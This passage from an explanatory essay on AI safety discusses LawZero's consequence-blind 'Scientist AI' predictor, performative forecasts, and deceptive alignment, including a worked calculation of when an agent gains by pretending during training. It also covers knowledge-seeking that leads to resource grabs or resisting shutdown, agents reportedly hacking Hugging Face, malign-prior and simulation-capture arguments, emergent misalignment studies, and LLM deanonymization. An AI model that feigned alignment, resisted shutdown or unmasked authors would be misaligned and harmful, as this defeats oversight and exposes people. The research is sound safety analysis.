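Training must also be consequence-blind, and Bengio and colleagues apply this requirement to developers too. Developers may not choose between saved versions of the Predictor by looking at what happened after people used them. Companies might find this rule hard to follow, since they normally keep the products that work out well for them.

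Before releasing an answer, separate code uses the Predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the risk of certain harms. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether a procedure would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would, but also a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the code withholds the answer.

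Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

Bengio and colleagues group all possible Predictors by their training loss. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance of training producing a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in 10,000. The theorem doesn't give values for R and C. Bengio and colleagues argue that both are small, because causing serious harm would take many false reassurances that fit together, and training never rewards such reassurances.

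This argument is most convincing if each false reassurance is a separate accident. Twenty independent errors, each with a probability of one in ten, would all occur together once in 10²⁰ cases. But a single internal objective could produce all 20, and then they would be about as likely as the objective itself. Hubinger and colleagues describe an internal optimizer as a compressed version of all the behavior it produces. Bengio and colleagues reply that the harmful pattern is rare whatever produces it, and that training would favor it only by accident. Their reply shows that nothing in the training rewards a hidden objective, but it doesn't show how common such objectives are among networks that predict well.

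The proof covers only dangers that come from the Predictor's own hidden goals, not honest mistakes or deliberate misuse. The design it describes is also incomplete, because Bengio and colleagues specify what separating facts from claims must achieve but don't provide an algorithm for it.

### Predictions that influence events

A footballer who predicts that his team will lose can make the prediction come true by playing badly. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, which means that it normally rewards honest forecasts. But *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that most work on such rules assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the event, an assumption John McCarthy stated explicitly in 1956.

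Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, studied what happens without it. Predictions that influence what they predict are called performative. In their example, a newspaper's AI announces the probability p of a run on a bank, and readers use the announcement to decide whether to withdraw their money. The actual probability of a run then becomes:

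f(p) = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

Three announcements are self-confirming. If the AI announces a 10% probability of a run, the probability is 10%, and the same is true of 60% and 90%. All three are equally accurate, so we can't choose between them on accuracy alone, but depositors would certainly prefer 10%.

A forecaster that took its own influence into account would have even worse incentives. The expected log loss is 0.33 for announcing 10% or 90%, and 0.67 for 60%. According to the formula, the lowest loss comes from announcing about 97%, which leads to a run about 94% of the time and has an expected loss of 0.25. To get this slightly better score, the forecaster would make a bank run almost certain and report a probability it knew was wrong.

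Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Under fairly mild assumptions, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never self-confirming. For yes-or-no questions, they can design scoring rules that make the error as small as they like if the forecaster's influence is limited, but this is impossible with more than two possible outcomes. Chan also found that proper rules can reward manipulation, and constructed a simple class of rules for yes-or-no questions that avoids it (*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, 2022).

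These incentives exist only if something selects forecasts by their score after they have influenced events. Consequence-blind training doesn't do this, but forecasts from an AI trained this way can still influence events. Suppose the newspaper repeatedly retrains its AI to announce how often bank runs followed its last announcement. The forecasts will settle at 10% if the AI starts below 60%, and at 90% if it starts above. The AI's first guess may therefore determine what happens to the bank, even though the AI never prefers one outcome to the other.

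One way to avoid the problem is to ask a counterfactual question, such as how likely a run would be if the newspaper published nothing. The answer doesn't depend on what the AI says, but it may no longer be accurate once the newspaper publishes it. Bengio and colleagues instead have the Predictor estimate what would happen after each possible announcement. The surrounding code then uses explicit criteria to choose among the self-confirming announcements. Choosing 10% because a bank run would be bad reflects a preference about outcomes, but in this design people can see and change that preference.

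Explanations of finished events mostly avoid the problem, since saying that a full disk caused yesterday's crash has no effect on whether the disk was full. But some hidden causes are still present when the explanation is published. If a newspaper attributes recent withdrawals from a bank to depositors' loss of confidence, the report may cause other depositors to lose confidence too.

### Turning an explainer into an agent

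A program that only rates chess moves becomes a chess player if someone always makes the move it rates highest. Likewise, a traveller could use an accurate predictor to compare both routes to the station and take the better one. A few lines of code could replace the traveller without any change to the predictor.

LawZero's *The Scientist AI* describes agency as a combination of intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the means to act), each of which comes in degrees. LawZero wants to build a system with intelligence but little of the other two. But the code around a predictor can supply both, so an explainer that is safe alone may not be safe as part of a larger system.

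The code that withholds dangerous answers already plans in the ordinary sense, because it decides whether to release an answer based on what the release would lead to. Its only options are to answer or stay silent. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the same kind of mathematics could also be used to build an agent on top of the predictor, with guarantees of its own, but the 2026 proof doesn't cover the safety of such agents.

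An explainer may still be less dangerous than an agent. Suppose travellers announce that they will always take the route with the lower estimated chance of success. An honest predictor's estimates stay the same, but an agent that wanted the travellers to take route A would now give route A the lower estimate. With an honest predictor, the objective is in the surrounding code, where people can read and remove it. This advantage disappears if the surrounding program is itself a trained network with an objective that nobody can read.

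### When explaining requires action

Sometimes the available evidence can't settle which explanation is right. In the earlier example, the server crashed because of a full disk, faulty memory or both. The three possibilities have probabilities of 0.47, 0.47 and 0.05, so the expected log loss on the true explanation is 0.86. Testing the memory would reduce the expected loss to 0.17. An explainer therefore has a reason to run the test if it can and if its developers reward it for accuracy.

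Choosing this test is planning, with knowledge as the goal. Most such plans are harmless, but the same reasoning could favor breaking into a computer that holds the answer. Finding the best explanation may also take more computation than the system has. Deciding which hypothesis to examine next is harmless if the amount of computation is fixed, but a system that can obtain more computers has a reason to get them. Resisting shutdown could also help the system reach an answer, since it can't finish its investigation once it is shut down.

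AI agents may already have taken harmful action in pursuit of knowledge. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the AI evaluation group METR concluded that the OpenAI agents that hacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026 seemed mainly to be trying to understand how they were scored.

A system's interest in how it is scored doesn't show what else it wants. Hubinger and colleagues argue that an optimizer whose goals extend beyond its current training has a reason to find out what the training rewards, to learn whether training will change its goals. It has this reason even if its goals already match what the developers want, since it can't know in advance that they match. A system trained with rewards may also want to know the scoring method just to get a higher score.

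Bengio and colleagues consider the objection that even a goal of accurate prediction would lead a capable system to seek resources. They answer that the Predictor learns from a fixed dataset, so training never rewards it for influencing which data it receives. It also keeps no memory between questions, which would make a long investigation difficult. In LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), separate code that people can inspect does any searching or tool use. This code would still have to determine which evidence is worth gathering and what it may do to get it, so the danger of gathering evidence moves from the Predictor to the code.

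### Why deceptive alignment needs both

Deceptive alignment is the possibility that a system behaves well in training only so that training won't change its objective, and then pursues that objective once it is safe to do so. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate it with an agent on a small grid. Its developers want it to go to corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. It plays five rounds, and only the first two are training. If it goes to B during training, the developers' algorithm will change its objective to A, and it will have reached B just once. If it goes to A in both training rounds, it can go to B in the other three.

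In that example, the agent knows which rounds are training. Suppose instead that it faces one round that is training with probability p, followed by three that certainly aren't. Going to A now guarantees three later visits to B. Going to B now gives four visits if the round isn't training, but only one if it is:

4 × (1 − p) + 1 × p = 4 − 3p

This is less than three when p is greater than one third, so the agent should pretend in that case. The probability p comes from an inference about a hidden cause, much like a model's estimate that it is being tested. The number of visits to B measures how well an outcome satisfies a preference.

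Neither alone is enough for deception. An agent with no preference between the corners could be certain it was in training and still have no reason to pretend. An agent that wanted to reach B but never suspected it was in training would go there immediately, and training would correct it. An agent that cared only about reaching B in the present round would also go there immediately, even if it knew it was in training, because it would have nothing to gain from protecting its objective.

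Hubinger and colleagues set three conditions for deceptive alignment. The system must have an objective that extends beyond the next change to its parameters. It must also know that training is selecting it for something and have some idea what. And it must expect the threat of modification to end. Only the first condition requires a preference, since the other two are beliefs that a good explainer might form.

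Ordinary prediction can lead to such beliefs. For instance, a model that forecasts the shares of technology companies might infer its own situation from text about how developers train AI systems. Hubinger and colleagues are less sure where the long-term objective would come from, but think the most likely source is training on tasks that require planning across episodes. Consequence-blind training doesn't reward this kind of planning, but later reinforcement learning may.

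Good inference can also keep training from correcting a bad objective that a system already has. As a deceptive system gets better at working out what training rewards, it makes fewer mistakes that would reveal its real objective. Training then does little to change that objective, because the objective no longer affects the system's outputs.

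## What dangers belong to inference about the past itself?

A predictor with no preferences of its own can still do harm through what it infers about a text. If it correctly infers that a con artist wrote the first half of an email, it will write a convincing second half. It can also mistakenly attribute a text to a dangerous author, or identify an author who wanted to stay anonymous.

### Who would have written this?

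In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) imagine using a very strong predictor to obtain research that nobody has done yet. For example, we might give it the opening of a paper that shows how to make advanced AI safe, and let it write the rest. To continue the paper, the predictor has to infer who would have written it.

They argue that the answer will increasingly be an AI. AI systems write a growing share of the text on the internet, and as they improve, high quality becomes evidence of an AI author. In 1990, an exceptionally strong chess game almost certainly came from top human players, but by 2022 it almost certainly came from a machine.

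Suppose a predictor estimates that one paper in 1,000 comes from an AI far more capable than people. If 10% of the AI's papers and 1% of human papers are good, a good paper has about a 1% chance of being the AI's. But if 10% of the AI's papers and one in a million human papers contain a full solution to AI safety, a paper with a full solution has a 99% chance of being the AI's.

The AI might be misaligned, with aims its developers didn't want. It might then write a false solution to manipulate its readers, and the predictor would produce its best guess at that text. The predictor needn't have seen any writing by such an AI, as long as it understands that one could exist. The predictor needn't be superintelligent either. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to a human researcher who tries to do exactly what a malign superintelligence would do, and whose advice we shouldn't trust.

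They discuss eight remedies and find problems with all of them.

| Remedy | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Accept only proofs that a machine can check | Few useful answers take this form |
| Describe a world where advanced AI is unlikely | An advanced AI may already exist and fake the evidence |
| Train on old data and predict only the past | This leaves less data and fewer uses |
| Describe a world where AI is probably safe | We need to know how to make AI safe |
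| Ask the model how to prompt it | A predicted AI may write this answer too |
| Divide the work among many short, separate runs | Every run may add to the risk |
| Remove AI-written text from the training data | Some may remain, and an AI could get people to write what it wants |
| Ask only for what people could plausibly write | This gives up any ability beyond that |

The second remedy fails because a prompt can only supply observations, such as news reports that a disaster has destroyed the factories that make AI chips. Suppose the predictor assigns a probability of one in 1,000 to a malign superintelligence already existing, and one in 10,000 to the reports appearing if no superintelligence exists. If a superintelligence would certainly fake the reports, then given the reports, it is about ten times as likely to exist as not. Hubinger and colleagues also point out that the approach seems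 to work only if we were going to be safe anyway, because a predictor will imitate safe AI if it assigns a high probability to AI being safe.

The argument that a predictor may attribute a text to a superintelligence depends on the predictor treating the prompt as accurate. Given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", a version of GPT-3.5 wrote that no single solution exists. A human author who exaggerates is a much simpler explanation for such a title than a superintelligence. We could add evidence that the solution is real, such as expert endorsements, but this would also make a human author less likely.

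The evidence for this danger is almost entirely theoretical. In one test, GPT-3.5 ended an article about the future of AI by attributing it to "an AI writer", but further training after pretraining may have biased it towards calling itself an AI. A learned association between very good text and AI authors could lead to the same mistake, so the danger doesn't require search. Hubinger and colleagues also mention the possibility that a model is just a loose collection of rules of thumb, and such a model might never infer an author.

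### Explanations that contain agents

An explanation can also be dangerous because it contains agents who know that someone is using it. Mark Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, develops an argument of this kind by Paul Christiano about Solomonoff induction, the idealised method whose hypotheses are all possible computer programs. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A program that is n bits long has a prior weight of about 2⁻ⁿ, however long it takes to run.
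2. Some short programs simulate entire universes, because simple laws can produce a complicated world.
3. Intelligent agents evolve in some of these universes, and some of them work out that predictors elsewhere use this method to make important decisions.
4. The agents control part of their program's output and make it match the data that such a predictor has seen.
5. Their program may be shorter than the true explanation, which has to specify both the laws of the predictor's universe and the place in it where the data come from. The agents can work out for themselves which data are worth imitating.
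6. When an important decision depends on the next prediction, the agents change the output to influence it.

Both programs predict the same data until the last step, so no earlier evidence can favor the true one. If the agents' program is ten bits shorter, it keeps 1,024 times as much weight. Averaging over hypotheses limits the total loss but not its timing. If the true program has a prior weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the predictor can lose at most 1,000 bits more than it would have by using that program from the start. It loses about ten bits each time it gives the actual outcome a probability of one in 1,000, so it can make about 100 such errors, and the agents could save them for the decisions that matter most.

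In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Cole Wyeth (2025) takes the argument more seriously than before because Solomonoff induction does not model itself as running on a computer. This seems unreasonable, since anything that reasons about our universe is also part of it. Wyeth thinks the agents in Christiano's argument could exploit this mistake, but still has many reservations.

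A related argument, which Hubinger and colleagues call anthropic capture, uses simulations instead of programs. A future malign AI could run many simulations of a predictor, each with the same data as the real one. If there were 99 simulated copies and the predictor considered itself equally likely to be any of the 100, it would assign a probability of 0.99 to being in a simulation. It would then predict whatever it expected the simulation to show next. The real predictor would reason the same way, so the malign AI could control its output too. An unlikely prompt could also make a predictor suspect that it is in a simulation, because lucky coincidences are easy to arrange in one.

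One reply, from a commenter on Wyeth's post, is that nobody can run Solomonoff induction, so a real machine would have to use an approximation, and the argument may not apply to it. For example, a prior that penalised long running times would give very little weight to a program that simulated a whole universe to predict one stream of data. But this reply is weaker against anthropic capture, because a predictor could reason about the simulators without simulating them, as people do when they discuss the argument.

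Real training also doesn't start from a list of all programs weighted by length. Gradient descent builds on whatever already lowers the loss, and assuming that hidden agents control the data predicts the training text no better than a plainer explanation does. A language model's training data can include descriptions of simulations, but nothing obvious would lead the model to apply the idea to its own predictions. In practice, the closest case is a model inferring that its environment may be a test, with its developers as the simulators.

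No experiment supports either argument. Both also depend on search more than the other dangers in this section do, because a predictor would have to give weight to an explanation very different from any that its training rewarded.

### Inferring a bad character

Companies train most chatbots to write as one character, an AI assistant. If further training changes what a model infers about this character, the change could affect everything the model writes.

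In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model (trained it further on a small dataset) on 6,000 examples in which the assistant gave users insecure code they hadn't asked for, without warning them. The model then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. This spread of bad behaviour is called emergent misalignment. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports that the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions the researchers had fixed in advance. The misalignment largely disappeared when the users in the training data asked for the insecure code for a security course.

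Nadaf contrasts two explanations. On the inference account, the code is evidence about who is writing, and someone who secretly writes insecure code may also give bad advice on other subjects. On the accumulation account, some of the changes that help the model write insecure code happen to affect its other behaviour. The result with the security course supports the inference account, because the course provides a legitimate reason for writing the code and so leaves little reason to suspect its author.

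Other studies found representations of character that seem to contribute to misalignment. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) reports that Wang and colleagues identified a "toxic persona" feature that responds to quotes from morally questionable characters, and that steering it increased or reduced misalignment. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) steered a single feature in an aligned model and got misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They searched a million web documents for the source of such features and found stories about villains and domination.

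Nadaf showed Qwen2.5-14B the same answers attributed to a reckless speaker and to a careful one, and recorded how its activations differed. Removing these differences throughout a later fine-tuning run reduced misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the differences to the original model raised its misalignment to as much as 45.4%. However, the removal also stopped the model from learning the bad behaviour in the training data, so it may have done more than stop that behaviour from spreading to other contexts. The security-course result also didn't replicate in this model. Insecure code led to misalignment rates of 1.8% to 5.2%, and the educational version led to rates of 4.5% to 8.0%.

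### False answers and honest speakers

Training data can have this effect without containing anything harmful. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, trained Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers to mathematics problems. Misalignment on unrelated questions was 4% when the answers were slightly wrong and over 60% when they were most wrong.

They also trained the model on false versions of 12 recent news events, using two datasets for each. The answers in the first dataset came from a model told to assert the false version, and those in the second came from a model given a story in which that version was true. The researchers removed these prompts before training. For 11 of the 12 events, the second dataset caused less misalignment.

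Villegas-Suarez and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between what the model states and what it still represents as true. The inference account offers a similar explanation, since a person who repeats a false story may be honest if they believe it but is lying if they know it is false. But the researchers also measured traits such as dishonesty in the model's activations on the two datasets and found similar levels. If the model inferred a worse character from the first dataset, these measurements did not detect it.

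### How far does the character extend?

Li, Dai and colleagues (*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, 2026) argue that the fine-tuned model doesn't adopt a generally evil character. They measured how far each test question was from the fine-tuning data in the original model's activations. After fine-tuning, more distant questions got less harmful answers, with an average correlation of −0.73. When they instead told models to be evil, the average correlation was only −0.08.

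That average hides large differences between models. In one of the four, the correlation was about the same with the evil prompt (−0.66) as after fine-tuning (−0.65), and in another it was strongly positive. An inferred character can also be bad in limited ways. Someone who gives dangerous medical advice may be a quack who is honest about everything else, so the advice should be weaker evidence of how they behave on other subjects. The finding therefore counts against a complete change of character more than against inference. Putting the same content in code instead of advice or conversation roughly halved the misalignment, which is harder to explain by inference.

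Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) show in *Conditional misalignment* that a model can also keep two characters separate. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful conversation. The model gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of standard questions, but to 25.0% when a system prompt asked for the answer in a Python template. An ideal predictor might do something similar if it had learned that one author writes the code and another writes the conversations.

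Their other results are harder to explain as good inference. GPT-4.1, trained on the security-course version of the code, became misaligned when a new prompt mentioned educational purposes. They also studied inoculation prompting, in which developers add a statement to the training data that makes the bad behaviour seem acceptable. Statements with similar wording later triggered misalignment, even when they meant the opposite. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found that negating such a prompt often still produced misaligned behaviour, although this varied widely between training runs. These models seem to have associated certain phrases with bad behaviour, largely regardless of what the phrases meant.

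Some of the change may also come from damage to the model's ability to portray characters. Costa and Vicente asked GPT-4o to rate moral statements while playing 100 different people. It chose the most extreme ratings 19% of the time before fine-tuning and 73% after training on insecure code. Training on secure code raised the figure to 48%, so harmless fine-tuning accounts for part of the increase.

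How far a lesson spreads also depends on which layers are trained. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models on dangerous medical advice and found that the rate of unsafe medical answers predicted the rate of unsafe answers about home repairs. When they trained only the last three layers, a strong effect on medical answers spread less than when they trained only the first three. The evidence about who wrote the advice was the same in both cases, so the inference account needs to explain why the layers matter.

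Emergent misalignment is well established by experiment, but whether to interpret it as inference is still disputed. None of these accounts requires search, because gradient descent can strengthen representations the model already has without comparing possible authors.

### Inferring the right author

Some inferences do harm because they are correct. People reveal their age, job or home town in many small ways, so a model may treat them differently because of facts they never mentioned, as the earlier experiment on a chatbot's estimates of its users suggests.

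Weak clues about who wrote an anonymous post add up quickly. Suppose there are 1,000 possible authors, and each clue is twice as likely if a particular person wrote the post as if someone else did. Ten independent clues multiply the odds by 1,024, which raises that person's probability from 0.1% to about 51%. With a million possible authors, reaching the same probability takes only ten more clues. A learned mapping can combine such clues without search. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (2026) tests for this danger by asking a model to infer an author's personal attributes from the content, context and style of their posts.

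In experiments published in 2023, Staab and colleagues reported that GPT-4 could infer attributes such as location, income and sex from Reddit comments with up to 85% accuracy, at about a hundredth of the cost of human investigators. Newer systems also try to identify the author. In *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) tested a system that combines a language model's reasoning with statistical measures of writing style. They reported high accuracy on large collections of news articles, particularly when the system could use a database. Search matters more for identifying an author than for inferring someone's age, because identification may require finding candidates and checking each against the text.

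Better inference makes this danger worse, so the most direct defence is to remove the evidence. Zhang and Zhang used their system's reasoning to find the clues that identified an author, then had the text rewritten to hide them. This made authors harder to identify while preserving the meaning. But rewriting can't remove every clue, because some are part of what the author wants to say. Someone complaining about a small company has to describe the problem, which only a few people may know about.
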